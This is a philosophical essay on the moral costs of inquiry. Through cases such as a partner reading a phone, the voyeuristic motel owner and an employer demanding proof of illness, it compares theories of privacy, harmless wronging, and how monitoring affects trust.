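# The Moral Costs of Inquiry: Privacy, Suspicion, Deception and Access

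## How finding something out can wrong a person

Inquiry is anything a person does to find something out, from asking a question to searching a database. Most of it needs no defence, but people may object to inquiry about themselves, and sometimes they are right to object even though the discovery is true, does them no damage and is never shared. The ethics of inquiry deals with these objections. It belongs partly to moral philosophy and partly to privacy law, and it applies to anyone who investigates, including spouses, employers, police officers, reporters and now AI agents that search on someone's behalf.

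Three small cases show the range of ways that finding something out can wrong a person. A woman reads the messages on her partner's phone while he is in the shower. She finds nothing, puts the phone back and never mentions it. A man becomes interested in a stranger he saw on a train and spends an evening compiling everything he finds about her on the open web into one file: her employer, her running route, her sister's wedding photographs, the street visible behind her in a picture. An office worker calls in sick for the first time in four years, and the manager asks for a photograph of the thermometer.

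Most people will feel that something is wrong in each case, but it is hard to find one description that fits them all. The woman looked where she had no right to look. The man looked only at pages that anyone could open, so the problem, if there is one, must be the file. The manager learned a temperature that the worker would probably have volunteered, but the request itself was hurtful.

Moralists have worried about prying since antiquity. Plutarch wrote an essay against the busybody who pries into what people keep locked away, and more than a thousand years later Thomas Aquinas counted *curiositas* among the vices while praising *studiositas*, or studiousness. Aquinas held that knowing a truth should be judged separately from wanting and pursuing it. *Epistemic restraint and the vice of curiosity* (2012) recounts this history, and its main argument is that modern philosophers of knowledge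 have written at length about the traits that help people acquire knowledge but very little about knowing when to stop. Curiosity about other people can also be a virtue, according to Bortolotti and Murphy-Hollies (2023) in *Why We Should Be Curious about Each Other*, but it falls short of one when the motive or the judgement behind it is poor.

### Wronging and harming

A person can be wronged without being harmed. Harming someone means leaving them worse off, while wronging them means violating a claim they have, something they can demand of others as their due. Because the two usually happen together, it is easy to overlook the complaint of someone who was wronged but not harmed.

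Bowen (2022), in *Robust Rights and Harmless Wronging*, gives two cases against that assumption. In one, a housemate plays a round of Russian roulette with a sleeping woman as the target. No bullet fires, and the housemate never does it again. In the other, an airline attendant takes a dislike to a passenger and refuses to let her board, and the plane then crashes, killing everyone on it. On the standard account, one person harms another only by making them worse off than they would otherwise have been. By that measure, neither woman was harmed, and the attendant's refusal saved the passenger's life. Yet Bowen finds it intuitive that the housemate and the attendant each violated a right. On hearing the full story, each victim would think that somebody had wronged her, not just that somebody had behaved badly, as one might think of a collector who burns a rare manuscript.

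Many philosophers think that rights exist to protect people's interests, so it is not obvious why a harmless act would violate one. Bowen's answer borrows an idea from the philosopher Timothy Williamson. A ball balanced on the tip of a cone may never fall, but it is not safe, because it easily could. Bowen proposes that rights protect wellbeing both in the actual situation and in situations that could easily have come about. The gun could easily have fired, and the plane could easily have landed. David Owens, whose view Healey discusses, appeals to conventions instead. He holds that a trespass that damages nothing is a wrong only where a convention of property rights exists.

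Both explanations partly fit the case of the phone. The messages might easily have included something that would have ended the relationship or embarrassed a friend. Couples also have conventions about phones, and these vary widely. If these two had always used each other's phones freely, the complaint would be weaker, or there would be none.

Harm without wrong is more familiar. Bowen and Goodrich (2025) state that people can harm others without wronging them, and many inquiries do. Suppose an auditor with every right to inspect the books finds that the cashier has been stealing. The cashier loses the job and perhaps goes to prison, but has not been wronged, because the cashier never had a claim that the auditor look away.

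An inquiry that would wrong someone may still be justified, depending on how much weight the wrong carries and of what kind. A moral cost is a moral reason against a way of finding something out, and other reasons may outweigh it. Cholbi (2023), in *Respect, Self-respect, and Self-knowledge*, argues that respect for other people often requires keeping a distance from facts about them, even when chance puts those facts within reach. For example, someone using a public computer ought to delete the last user's browsing history. Cholbi adds that if breaching that distance can be right on balance, it has to be right *despite* the disrespect, which still counts against it.

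A constraint is a stronger kind of moral reason against an act, because a modest gain in good results does not override it. *Epistemic restraint and the vice of curiosity* gives an example of an inquiry that violated one. In the Second World War, the Japanese army's Unit 731 tested anthrax and plague on Chinese civilians to learn how to use the diseases as weapons. Nobody thinks that slightly better data would have made the experiments slightly more acceptable. Reading a partner's messages is far less serious, but people still disagree about whether a constraint forbids it. Some think it is wrong unless there is real danger, while others think a bad enough period of doubt could justify it. They will agree about most cases but disagree when the only gain is peace of mind.

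### What is known and how it was learned

A person who objects to an inquiry may object to what the inquirer now knows, or to how the inquirer came to know it. The 2012 paper on restraint separates these objections using four cases about two neighbours, Tom and Jerry. In the first, Tom, a busybody, breaks into Jerry's house, reads his diary and learns that Jerry has cancer. In the second, Tom hurries out into his own yard to listen under Jerry's open window, and learns it from a phone call. In the third, a gossip tells Tom without his asking. In the fourth, Tom is visiting a relative in hospital when he sees Jerry leave the oncology ward in distress, remembers how heavily Jerry smokes and concludes that he has cancer. Jerry may hate Tom's knowing in all four cases, but Tom has done something wrong only in the first two.

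Skopek's *Untangling Privacy* builds a legal theory on this difference. A privacy loss is an outcome, in which others come to know or perceive something about a person, whereas a privacy violation depends on whether the path someone took breached the person's right. Skopek thinks scholars keep confusing the two, especially when they write about data mining. In one example, an employer rejects a job applicant because of a health trait inferred from parts of the application that had nothing to do with health. Many people see a privacy violation in such cases, often mistakenly in Skopek's view.

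Skopek (2016) argues in *Privacy in Numbers?* that algorithmic predictions about health often cause no loss of privacy, because they do not amount to justified true beliefs about the individual. Skopek also argues that predictions that do cause a loss still do not violate privacy, because drawing an inference cannot breach a privacy norm. In the hospital example, Jerry loses some privacy, but Tom's inference does not violate it. The rejected applicant may still have a complaint of unfair treatment. The appeal to inference may also have limits, because someone has to collect the information an inference rests on. If Tom had followed Jerry to the hospital three days running, he could hardly defend himself by saying that he had only drawn a conclusion.

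In another of the neighbour cases, privacy is violated but not lost. Tom tries to read the emails on Jerry's screen from his loft and fails. Jerry loses no privacy because Tom learns nothing, but Tom has still done something that a person who respected Jerry's privacy would not do. Someone could object that a violation has to succeed and that Tom only attempted one, but this is mostly a disagreement about the word "violation". If the wrong lies in how a person tries to find something out, Tom wronged Jerry even though he failed.

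American law reflects this idea in the tort of intrusion (a tort is a civil wrong for which the victim can sue). Bambauer (2012) reduces the tort to two elements, an observation and its offensiveness, and contrasts it with other models of privacy, which locate the harm in the resulting increase in knowledge. According to *The Boundaries of Privacy Harm*, privacy harms and privacy violations can each occur without the other, and the harms include the mere unwelcome sense of being observed. For example, someone who mistakenly believes that a neighbour is watching them may be miserable about it, though the neighbour has done nothing.

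Whether finding something out wrongs a person also depends on what is found out. If Tom had peered out of his loft to see what colour Jerry's curtains were, nobody would care. The paper that introduced Tom and Jerry treats content as the main factor: people have a reasonable interest in keeping back facts about their health, politics, religion or intimate life, and this interest makes prying a vice. The most sensible way to reconcile this with Skopek's view is to say that the content of a fact helps determine which ways of finding it out are wrong.

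Who is asking also matters. Cholbi observes that digging through a neighbour's trash to find out whether they have an alcohol problem is objectionable prying, while asking the same question about oneself is admirable. Closeness also makes prying less objectionable, since loving someone partly means wanting to know them. The woman with the phone therefore has a stronger justification than the man with the file, though probably not a sufficient one.

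### Where the wrong comes in

Moral risk enters an inquiry at several points. The method can hurt or degrade the people under study, which is why universities have boards to review experiments on human subjects. The question can also hurt or degrade people, because seriously asking whether a group deserves equal standing already puts that standing in doubt, however politely one asks. Once shared, the answer affects reputations, policies and what other people feel free to do.

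Complaints about an inquiry into a particular person fall into five kinds. The first is about looking, which includes seeing, hearing or reading what the person is entitled to keep closed. The second is about checking up on someone, where the test or the demand for proof is itself the affront, as with the thermometer. (In the paper on restraint, a father spends an evening at the theatre phoning the babysitter to compare her answers with the feed from a camera he has hidden at home.) The third is about combining scattered facts into a portrait that the person never gave to anyone. The fourth is about deceiving people into handing over information, by pretending to be somebody else or to want it for another purpose. The fifth is about entering a house, an account or a computer system without permission. A single investigation can involve several of these, as when someone breaks in and then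 looks around, which is what usually happens in a break-in.

### The duty to look

People complain with just as much reason about too little inquiry. A manager may sack a cashier because of a rumour, or a school may hire a driver without ringing the last employer. The victim may be someone whom a little more inquiry would have cleared.

*Do Your Homework!* turns this complaint into a right, called the degree of inquiry right. When a belief would undermine someone's interests, for instance in their reputation or relationships, that person has a right that others investigate up to a certain threshold before settling on it. Suppose a department hears a rumour that a colleague was once caught driving drunk. The rumour is enough to raise the question but not to settle it, whereas a video of the colleague at the wheel, shouting about being far too drunk to drive, would be enough to settle it.

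In a harder case from the philosophers Rima Basu and Mark Schroeder, a man who has been sober for eight months comes home from a reception where the visiting speaker spilled wine on his sleeve. His partner, Maria, smells the wine, and he can tell from her look that she thinks he has been drinking. Basu and Schroeder hold that the belief itself wrongs him. *Do Your Homework!* offers a different explanation, that Maria settled the question too quickly. If she had smelled the wine on his breath, the same belief might have been blameless.

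To check her suspicion, Maria could ask him, smell his breath, go through his pockets for receipts, ring the host of the reception, or look through his phone while he is in the shower. Each step would give her better grounds for her belief, but most would intrude on his privacy. Fairness seems to require her to gather evidence before she judges him, yet as her partner he would resent the ways she could gather it.

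Part of this conflict is only apparent. The degree of inquiry right protects people against hasty conclusions, so we can honour it by concluding less as well as by investigating more. The colleague in the rumour loses little if everyone else leaves the question open. The right also demands only an inquiry whose burdens are appropriate, and those burdens can include its effects on the person being investigated.

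People who have to act, however, cannot always suspend judgement. If the colleague has offered to drive the students to a conference on Friday, somebody must accept or decline, and leaving the question open amounts to an answer. In the last of the neighbour cases, Tom is a police officer and Jerry has been missing since the night of a murder. Tom breaks into Jerry's house, reads his diary for clues, and learns in passing about the cancer. The purpose arguably justifies the search, but Jerry has still lost his secret, and if he is innocent he did nothing to forfeit it. Most inquiries have less serious purposes than solving a murder, which makes the decision harder, and it remains unclear how far a duty to investigate extends when investigating harms someone.

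## Watching that is never discovered or used

The woman who read her partner's messages told nobody and did nothing with what she had read. If he could also never have found out, her case is the kind philosophers use to test theories of privacy. Because it involves no gossip, blackmail, embarrassment or fear, any wrong she did him must lie in the reading itself.

Doyle (2009), in *Privacy and Perfect Voyeurism*, argues that a perfect voyeur wrongs nobody. A perfect voyeur watches or listens covertly, and nobody ever discovers or publicises it. Doyle thinks that voyeurism that is discovered or publicised can do grave harm and to that extent deserves severe punishment. But the view seems to have an awkward result. If two men drill the same hole in the same wall and see the same things, but only one is discovered, then only that one has done anything wrong.

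Doyle rejects three attempts to show that the voyeur who keeps quiet has done wrong too. The best known is Stanley Benn's argument that covert watching deceives people about their own situation. A couple who believe they are alone decide what to say and do based on that belief, and the watcher, for his own reasons, has made it false. On this argument secrecy makes the watching worse, though the voyeur tells himself the opposite. But people often act on false beliefs about their surroundings without anyone wronging them, as when a couple think the thin walls of their flat are thick. Benn needs the watcher to be responsible for the mistake, which is easier to say of a man who installs a spyhole than of one whose attic window happens to overlook a bedroom.

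The other two attempts come from Daniel Nathan and James Moor. Macnish (2018), in *Government Surveillance and Why Defining Privacy Matters in a Post-Snowden World*, reports that Nathan treats privacy as control over information, while Moor, writing with Herman Tavani, describes it as protection from intrusion and information gathering. Doyle could accept either definition. The voyeur may have taken some of the couple's privacy, but that does not settle whether he has wronged them if the loss never affects their lives.

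Doyle admits that perfect voyeurism still seems wrong even though it does no harm. This is puzzling only to someone who thinks that every wrong involves a harm, and the case of the housemate who played Russian roulette with a sleeping woman is a reason to doubt that. Bowen explains that case by arguing that rights also protect people against what could easily have happened. The explanation covers most voyeurs, because most of them could easily have been caught. It applies less well to a hacker on another continent whom nobody could ever trace. If she wrongs the people she watches, the watching itself must breach a claim of theirs.

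### The motel owner's defence

Gerald Foos secretly watched guests at his Denver-area motel for decades, as the journalist Gay Talese recounted in *The Voyeur's Motel* (2016). Foos insisted that his watching was harmless because the guests didn't know about it. Boonin (2017) traces this defence to the adage that what you don't know can't hurt you, and objects to the view of harm behind it. If Boonin is right, voyeurism is not harmless even when it goes undetected.

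In any case, Foos was not a perfect watcher, and he could not really defend himself by saying that he only looked. WTVR's *Motel owner secretly watched guests have sex for 29 years* (2016) reports that he looked through fake ceiling vents, kept detailed notes, and wrote to Talese in 1980 about what he had seen. He wanted people to think of him as a sex researcher. IBTimes UK's *Motel owner secretly watched guests have sex, deal drugs and murder* reports that he also experimented on the guests. He left a suitcase in a room, let new arrivals learn that it supposedly held a thousand dollars, and waited to see who would hand it in. Two of the fifteen guests did.

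In an essay for The Point, Lowry Pressly imagines a hacker who, out of boredom, follows every keystroke a person makes and never does anything with the information. Pressly compares this spying with betrayal. People who discover that a friend has betrayed them are hurt because of the betrayal, and the discovery only makes them aware of it. So the bad thing had already happened before they found out.

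That seems right, but it could equally show that they had suffered a wrong without a harm. Pressly wants to show that there was a harm, and looks for it in how other people's knowledge helps to make us who we are. Someone whose searches nobody has seen can still become, for everyone else, a person who never had that interest or illness. Once the hacker has read the searches, their owner can no longer become that person for her. But the same would be true if the hacker had learned the information innocently. Jerry's neighbour, who worked out that Jerry had cancer from a chance meeting at the hospital, fixed Jerry's identity just as firmly as he would have by reading the diary. Pressly eventually half concedes that permission may matter after all.

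### Rights over bodies, beds and appearances

Judith Thomson explained the wrong without appealing to harm, in a 1975 article that much of the later debate responds to. In her example, you keep a pornographic picture in a wall safe, and your neighbour looks at it through the wall with an X-ray device. Thomson thinks he violates a right that comes with owning the picture, the right that nobody look at it without your permission. She thinks you have a similar right over your own body. According to course notes from Pomona College, people waive this right by walking down the street, but not by being at home. Rickless (2007), in *The Right to Privacy Unveiled*, calls such theories reductionist because they treat the right to privacy as nothing more than rights over property and the person, so it explains nothing that those rights don't.

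In Thomson's theory, the perfect watcher violates a right as soon as he looks, whatever happens afterwards. But the part of the theory based on property rights is shaky. T. M. Scanlon replied that you would have the same claim if the picture were borrowed and the safe were in a hotel room, as Pomona College's *Scanlon on privacy* records. At the motel, Foos himself owned the walls, vents and beds. Thomson can still appeal to the guests' rights over their bodies, but a general right not to be looked at is a strange starting point. People appear to have that right in bedrooms but not at bus stops because bedrooms are private, and if so, privacy explains the right rather than the reverse.

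The legal philosopher Arthur Ripstein imagines a man who lets himself into your home while you are out, without damaging the lock, and naps in your bed. He brings his own sheets, wears a hairnet and leaves no trace. You are no worse off and will never know. Ripstein thinks the man has still wronged you, because it is up to you, as its owner, to decide what your bed is used for, and he used it for a purpose of his own.

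Most people agree that the nap is wrong, which is a serious problem for anyone who defends the voyeur only on the ground that he did no damage. But this does not by itself show that the voyeur did wrong. The napper used your bed, whereas a man with a telescope across the road uses nothing of yours except the light coming out of the window. One could say that he uses *you*, as a show, but then looking would count as using somebody, and so would a good deal of ordinary people-watching. Ripstein's argument fits the intruder who climbs in to watch far better than the voyeur who stays outside.

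Andrei Marmor starts from a different interest, in how people present themselves. People show one side to colleagues and another to a lover, and Marmor holds that the right to privacy protects a reasonable measure of control over this. Menges (2024), in *The Right to Privacy and the Deep Self*, quotes his formulation that somebody violates the right when he manipulates the environment, without adequate justification, in ways that significantly reduce your ability to control what you reveal. Foos's vents fit this description closely. The guests had closed the door and drawn the curtains to control what they revealed, but the vents let him watch them anyway.

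The man with the telescope manipulates much less, and the perfect watcher's victims still present themselves to friends, employers and each other exactly as they please. They have lost control only over how they appear to one man they will never knowingly meet, and it takes some argument to show that this control is an important interest. Menges also objects that someone can badly damage your control over how you present yourself without seeming to invade your privacy. Suppose you email friends abroad to say that you have fallen in love, and your housemate, to make your life difficult, hacks the email service so that nobody can decipher the message. Nobody has learned anything about you, and it would be odd to complain that he had invaded your privacy.

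### The diary in the café

Menges's example belongs to a long dispute over what privacy is. On the control account, people lose privacy when they lose control over who can access their information. On the access account, they lose it only when someone actually accesses that information. Mainz and Uhrenfeldt (2020), in *Too Much Info*, restate this as a dispute about rights. On their description, both sides hold that a violation requires an involuntary loss of control over access, and access theorists add that someone must actually have accessed the information.

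Macnish defends the access account with the example of a diary left in a coffee shop. Its owner comes back half an hour later and sees it, closed, on a stranger's table. The stranger explains that she saw him leave without it and has looked after it without reading it. He had no control over the diary during that time, but Macnish thinks he lost no privacy, and the owner's relief seems to support this.

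Macnish then varies the story. The stranger might have read the diary out of prurience and handed it back with a lie, intending to take it no further. She might have read it and demanded £100,000 for her silence. Or she might not have opened it, but guessed from the owner's face that it held something scandalous and demanded the money anyway. The prurient reader takes the owner's privacy but leaves everything else as it was. Macnish judges that the bluffing blackmailer does greater harm, making his life a misery without taking any of his privacy.

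The prurient reader in the café is another example of the perfect watcher. Macnish, unlike Doyle, counts her reading as an invasion of privacy and as a harm, though one with no further effects. He gives little argument for calling it a harm, but the point of the example does not depend on that claim.

It does bear on bulk surveillance. In 2013 Edward Snowden revealed that the American and British signals intelligence agencies, the NSA and GCHQ, were collecting vast numbers of internet and telephone records, most of which no analyst ever read. Critics called this a massive invasion of privacy, and the agencies denied it. Macnish thinks the two sides were using different definitions of privacy and that the agencies had the better one, under which you lose no privacy if nobody opens your emails.

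This helps the agencies less than it seems to, because Macnish argues that taking control of people's information can harm them more than reading it would. While the diary is in his pocket, its owner decides what happens to it and bears the consequences. Once a stranger has it, she makes the decisions and keeps any profit while he suffers any harm, which encourages her to take risks at his expense. When a government holds people's messages and they cannot tell whether it has read them, they may sensibly act as though it has and stay away from a lawful demonstration. Macnish thinks critics who talk only about privacy make it easy for the agencies to reply that they look at very little.

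One might object that the agencies deliberately collected people's emails rather than finding them lying on a café table. Macnish answers with the example of a spy who points a laser microphone at a couple's window. If the couple suspect it and play music against the glass, the spy has tried and failed to violate the privacy of their conversation. He has still done wrong, even though the conversation stayed private. This works as a defence of the definition, but Macnish thereby concedes that a good part of what is wrong with spying happens before anyone learns anything.

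### Inness's objections and the revised control account

Julie Inness, whom Macnish regards as the most thorough defender of the control account, had three complaints about the access account. It makes privacy morally neutral, although people speak of privacy as something good. It implies that a castaway has a great deal of privacy. It also implies that Robinson Crusoe loses some privacy when he is rescued, though he would hardly thank his rescuer for that loss. Macnish replies that privacy does not cover every fact about a person, so a rescuer who sees that Crusoe has grown a beard takes nothing private from him. He adds that privacy is not always good, since it also shelters robbers and people who beat their spouses.

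Inness also thought that the access account rules out shared privacy. When she shows a trusted friend a personal letter, she lets the friend into her private life and does not feel that she has less privacy. Macnish thinks she does give up a little, in exchange for intimacy, which is worth more. Their intuitions conflict, and it is hard to see what would settle the disagreement.

Her remaining complaint is harder to answer. A man looks in at her bedroom window, and she hides under the bed before he can see her. Access theorists have to say that he only threatened her privacy, but she would surely shout that he was invading it. Macnish replies that people in her position are not choosing their words for accuracy, and that the man did invade a private *space* by looking into the room. He says the same of a visitor who walks into your bedroom without permission after you have described everything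 in it. These verdicts are sensible, but they mean that access to information cannot be the whole of privacy, even for Macnish, who accepts that a person can also have privacy in a place.

Control theorists have tried to remove the worst implications of their account. Mainz and Uhrenfeldt point out that "control" is ambiguous. It cannot mean the power to convey information, because then a man who put his fingers in his ears to avoid hearing about a colleague's sex life would be violating the colleague's privacy. They take it to mean the ability to stop someone who tries to get the information. On that reading, the kind stranger in the café takes away no control that matters, because she never tries to get the information. They also argue that there is some reason to prefer the control account.

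Menges revises the idea of control more drastically. Most control theorists have assumed that having control means having an effective choice, but the café and the hacked email both show problems with that assumption. On Menges's Deep Self View, control depends on whether information that reaches other people does so because of who you are and what you care about. Others have a duty to you not to make your personal information flow unless the flow expresses, and does not conflict with, your deep self, meaning your stable intrinsic desires. Weightier considerations can override this duty, so reading your emails to prevent doomsday would infringe your right but be justified.

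Menges deliberately makes desires of this kind a modest requirement. Menges's three-year-old daughter, who has chickenpox and loves it when her grandfather nurses her, has no views about her own desires, yet telling him that she is ill surely does not infringe her privacy. Her case counts against an earlier option, which was to ask whether you want to have the desires behind the disclosure.

The Deep Self View gives the same answer as the access account about the unread diary, because no information has flowed. The two views differ when the owner comes back and asks the stranger to read the last page. An access theorist has to say that the owner loses some privacy, while Menges can say that the owner is simply exercising his right to privacy. The perfect watcher infringes that right in the people he watches, because what he sees reaches him regardless of what matters to them. This seems to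 me the best account of the perfect watcher that a control theory can give, though a reader inclined to ask Marmor why control over a stranger's impressions matters so much can ask Menges the same question.

### Seeing without believing

Access theorists also face an ambiguity about what counts as getting information. Many assume that it means coming to believe something on good grounds. Munch and Mainz (2023), in *To Believe, or Not to Believe*, think this is too narrow. Their counterexample is a drunk who X-rays a woman's safe and sees a nude photograph of her. He knows that he tends to hallucinate when drunk, so he dismisses what he sees. He forms no belief about her body or the safe, and given his history he would not be justified in forming one, but she has still lost privacy to him.

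They therefore propose a hybrid view. You have privacy about a personal matter, with respect to another person, if and only if that person neither has a warranted belief about it nor perceives it. The definition includes belief as well as perception because someone can work out a private fact without seeing anything, as Jerry's neighbour did. Perceiving also has to involve some understanding. A man who opens your diary but cannot read the language sees the ink without learning what you wrote.

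The addition matters most when someone watches repeatedly. Suppose someone X-rays a safe, learns everything that is in it, and X-rays it again a little later. He learns nothing new, yet he seems to violate the owner's privacy a second time. A defender of the belief-based account could answer that he does learn something, because he learns that the contents are still there. Munch and Mainz reply that he may already have been sure of that if he knew that the owner was on holiday and the safe was a good one. They also give the example of a stolen pornographic photograph. A thief who lays it face down on the table and a thief who turns it over both update their beliefs about where it is, but turning it over is much worse, and it is hard to explain why without mentioning what the thief sees.

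Staring raises the same issue in public. Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu hold that the right to privacy is a right that others not acquire and sustain certain true beliefs about you. They infer that it doesn't protect you against staring, because a glance violates no right and the mere passage of time cannot create one. Lundgren (2021), in *Why Extending Actions Through Time Can Violate a Moral Right to Privacy*, imagines a gust of wind that carries off a stranger's clothes. You cannot help seeing, but if you keep looking you acquire more true beliefs about the stranger's body, so you violate the right even as Persson and Savulescu define it. Lundgren adds that people who go out in public consent to being seen, but not to being gawked at. The argument from beliefs must stop applying at some point, however, because after ten minutes there is probably little left to learn. The stranger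 presumably still has a complaint then, and the hybrid view still applies.

### Unread, forgotten and used

We can compare these theories on three cases: someone collects your private papers but never reads them, someone reads them and forgets, and someone reads them and uses the information. In each case, you did not agree to it and no emergency justified it.

| Theory | Collected but unread | Read but forgotten | Read and used |
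|---|---|---|---|
| Only harm counts (Doyle) | Nothing wrong if nobody finds out | Nothing wrong if nobody finds out | Wrong so far as the use does harm |
| Rights over person and property (Thomson) | No wrongful looking, though taking the papers may breach a property right | Wrong from the moment of looking | The looking is wrong, and the use may be a further wrong |
| Unauthorised use of what is yours (Ripstein) | Wrong if the collector took or used your things | The same | The same |
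| Self-presentation (Marmor) | Wrong if it seriously reduces your control | Wrong | Wrong |
| Control account (Inness) | Privacy violation | Privacy violation | Privacy violation |
| Access account (Macnish) | No privacy loss, but perhaps serious harm | Privacy violation | Privacy violation, with other harms added |
| Deep Self View (Menges) | No infringement | Infringement | Infringement |
| Hybrid view (Munch and Mainz) | No privacy loss | Privacy loss, even if no belief ever formed | Privacy loss |

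The theories disagree most about the unread archive. The access account seems to me the better use of the word "privacy", but the choice of word matters little, since Macnish and his opponents can agree that the collector has taken something from people. Pressly has since suggested that it might be "oblivion", a condition in which no information exists one way or the other. His later book argues that privacy protects this condition, according to The Nation (2025). An archive ends it as soon as somebody creates the archive. Whether an archive stays unread when only software goes through it is a separate problem. Macnish set that problem aside in 2018 but, as Munch and Mainz report, argued in 2020 that computers take nobody's privacy, because they do not understand what they store and analyse.

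Forgetting the information makes little difference to whether privacy was violated. Mainz and Uhrenfeldt discuss a case from the control theorist Adam Moore, in which the man looking into your safe has no short-term memory and forgets every fact as soon as he learns it. Moore says that the man has still crossed a boundary he had no right to cross. An access theorist can agree, because the man did get the information, however briefly. His forgetting may restore your privacy, in the sense that nobody now knows what is in the safe, but it does not undo the violation. Pressly makes the same point about a thief who returns a stolen television after the Super Bowl.

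When the reader uses what she has read, nearly everyone agrees that she does wrong, but they disagree about how many wrongs she commits. Pomona College's *Doubts About the Right to Privacy* notes that Thomson separated rights that limit how others acquire information from rights that limit what they do with it. This distinction is most useful when the information is put to good use. According to IBTimes UK, Foos saw murder as well as sex through his vents. A watcher who reported a killing would be putting what he saw to excellent use, and if only harm counted, the other guests might have no complaint against him. But they could reasonably be glad that he called the police and still object to his having watched from the ceiling at all.

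## What checking up on someone says about them

The manager's request for a photograph of the thermometer was hurtful because he would not take the worker's word that she was ill. She had not called in sick for four years, yet he asked for evidence that he would need only if she might be lying. Theories of privacy do not explain the hurt, since she had already told him that she was ill and a temperature is hardly intimate.

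The employee could be complaining about her manager's suspicion, about the request that expresses it, or about the damage to their working relationship once she notices. These usually occur together, but each can occur alone. If he privately doubts her but only wishes her a quick recovery, he suspects her without making a request or harming the relationship. If he believes her but passes on a demand from head office without explaining it, he treats her as a possible liar without thinking she is one. And if he calls out of kindness to ask how she feels and she mistakes the call for a check, the relationship may suffer even though he neither suspected her nor checked on her story. Nobody has wronged her in that last case, so the damage cannot be what makes a check wrong, even if it is often what people regret most.

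Suspicion can itself be a ground for complaint. *The Routledge Handbook of Trust and Philosophy* (2020) cites the philosopher Katherine Hawley's point that someone who discovers he has wrongly distrusted a friend ought to feel remorse and apologise, whereas a mistake about how reliable she is normally calls for neither. For example, you don't owe a friend an apology for never noticing that she is reliably gregarious.

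Hawley's account of distrust helps to explain why asking a worker to prove she has a fever differs from tapping a barometer to check its reading. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust*, Hawley holds that people distrust someone when they think she has made a commitment but do not count on her to keep it. The worker who reports a fever has vouched for it, as a barometer cannot, so asking her for proof treats her as someone who may not keep that commitment.

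Some checks have nothing to do with honesty. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust*, trusting people means relying on them to be competent as well as willing, and a check can concern either. An accountant who goes over a colleague's sums may be looking for honest mistakes, which are no disgrace. If she is looking for missing money, she may do the same checks, but her colleague has much more reason to mind. People can therefore make a check less insulting by explaining what they are looking for, although those who suspect fraud also tend to say they are looking for honest mistakes.

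### Whether trust survives inspection

In 1986 the philosopher Annette Baier compared trust to "a fragile plant" that may die if someone inspects its roots, even if they were healthy. Jeremy Wanderer and Leo Townsend later gave the example of parents who watch their babysitter over a remote video feed. Most people would say these parents don't trust her. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar case in which one person trusts another to drive straight home from work, then secretly follows the car the whole way.

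Philosophers have drawn two conclusions from such cases. The strong thesis is that monitoring someone's performance of a task is incompatible with trusting them with it at that time. The moderate thesis is that monitoring erodes trust and can keep it from developing. Since the strong thesis is a claim about what trust is and the moderate thesis is a prediction about how monitoring affects people, the moderate thesis could be false even if the strong thesis is true.

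The usual argument for the strong thesis is that trust requires vulnerability. People who trust someone leave her some discretion and accept that she could betray them, a possibility that monitoring is meant to remove. But vulnerability comes in degrees. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that monitoring may reduce trust only after a certain threshold, though nobody has specified exactly where it lies. Parents who glance at the video feed once might therefore still trust the babysitter.

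The purpose of watching matters too. Suppose your brother offers to paint the fence opposite your kitchen window. You will see him at work all afternoon whether you want to or not, but this doesn't weaken your trust in him unless you start looking for boards he has missed. Both theses are therefore more plausible if they cover only monitoring meant to reduce the risk of being let down.

Other precautions against that risk seem harmless. Parents who lend a teenager the car can buy extra insurance without ceasing to trust the teenager. In *Trust and Contingency Plans*, Chae considers a less innocent precaution, a plan to punish the other person for defecting, made mainly to encourage trustworthy behaviour. Chae argues that someone who makes such a plan both seeks trust and undermines it. Insurance is different because it covers a crash whoever causes it and puts no pressure on the teenager,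 whereas a threat of punishment is directed at someone who might betray you.

The strong thesis does not imply that monitoring wrongs anyone. If the parents met the babysitter an hour ago, they have had little chance to form any trust in her, and she can hardly demand that they rely on her as they would on an old friend. They owe her honesty about the camera, but that is a different complaint. Checking seems more insulting the more someone has done to earn trust, which is why the thermometer request is worse after four years than it would be in the first week. Spouses expect still more trust from each other, and Lara Buchak's account of faith in a spouse includes a willingness to do without further evidence.

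### Couples after an affair

Couples therapy provides the best evidence against the moderate thesis. Suppose Sam and Alice have trusted each other for ten years when Sam accidentally sends Alice a message meant for someone he plans to spend the night with. He admits to an affair with a colleague. Alice agrees to stay if he ends it and limits contact with the colleague to work. Sam can promise to do both, but after months of lying, his promises are weak evidence that he will.

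Therapists who treat couples after an affair commonly support some monitoring. Glass describes unfaithful partners who give free access to their phones and computers and check in by video from wherever they are. One man kept his receipts and hotel bills, and invited his partner to sit beside him with a book while he used the computer. The monitoring should decrease as the unfaithful partner proves reliable, which Glass calls "lengthening the string". Hertlein and colleagues advise therapists to set a time limit, because otherwise the couple may settle permanently into the roles of guard and suspect. Warach and Josephs warn that the betrayed partner may become obsessed with the details of the affair and question the other relentlessly.

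If this advice is sound, monitoring sometimes helps restore trust, even when its purpose is to reduce the risk of another betrayal, so the moderate thesis is false as a general rule. A defender of the strong thesis can still say that Alice does not trust Sam while she reads his messages, and begins to trust him only as she stops. But it is also possible that Alice has kept some trust in Sam all along, since otherwise she would have left, and that she checks on him partly in the hope of trusting him fully again. The parents with the video feed have no such hope for the babysitter. If this description of Alice is right, she trusts Sam to a degree while monitoring him, and the strong thesis is false too.

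The evidence consists mostly of case studies and clinical advice. It makes it plausible that agreed monitoring can help, but it does not show that couples who do without it fare worse, so we cannot yet call monitoring indispensable. The moral position is clearer. Sam gave Alice cause to check, agreed to the checks, and knows when they will end. As far as we know, the woman who read her partner's messages while he was in the shower had none of these justifications.

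A couple without any betrayal between them are harder to judge. Margot has been dating Aiguo for two months. Her last partner disappeared with a large sum of her money, and the one before broke off their engagement without explanation. Aiguo has done nothing wrong, but Margot finds it hard to believe him when he says that he will pay for their trip. A short period of openness about money might help her trust him, and he might offer it gladly. He would be doing her a favour, though, because her distrust comes from what earlier partners did. If she went through his bank statements without asking, her history would explain her behaviour, but it would not give her a reason to suspect *him*.

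### Opening an inquiry without cause

People are often suspected because of what others have done or are thought to be like. In 1995, the night before he received the Presidential Medal of Freedom, the historian John Hope Franklin hosted a dinner at his Washington club. A woman there handed him her coat check and ordered him to bring her coat. The club's attendants all wore uniforms, and Franklin was evidently not in one. He was black, like most of the attendants and unlike most of the members.

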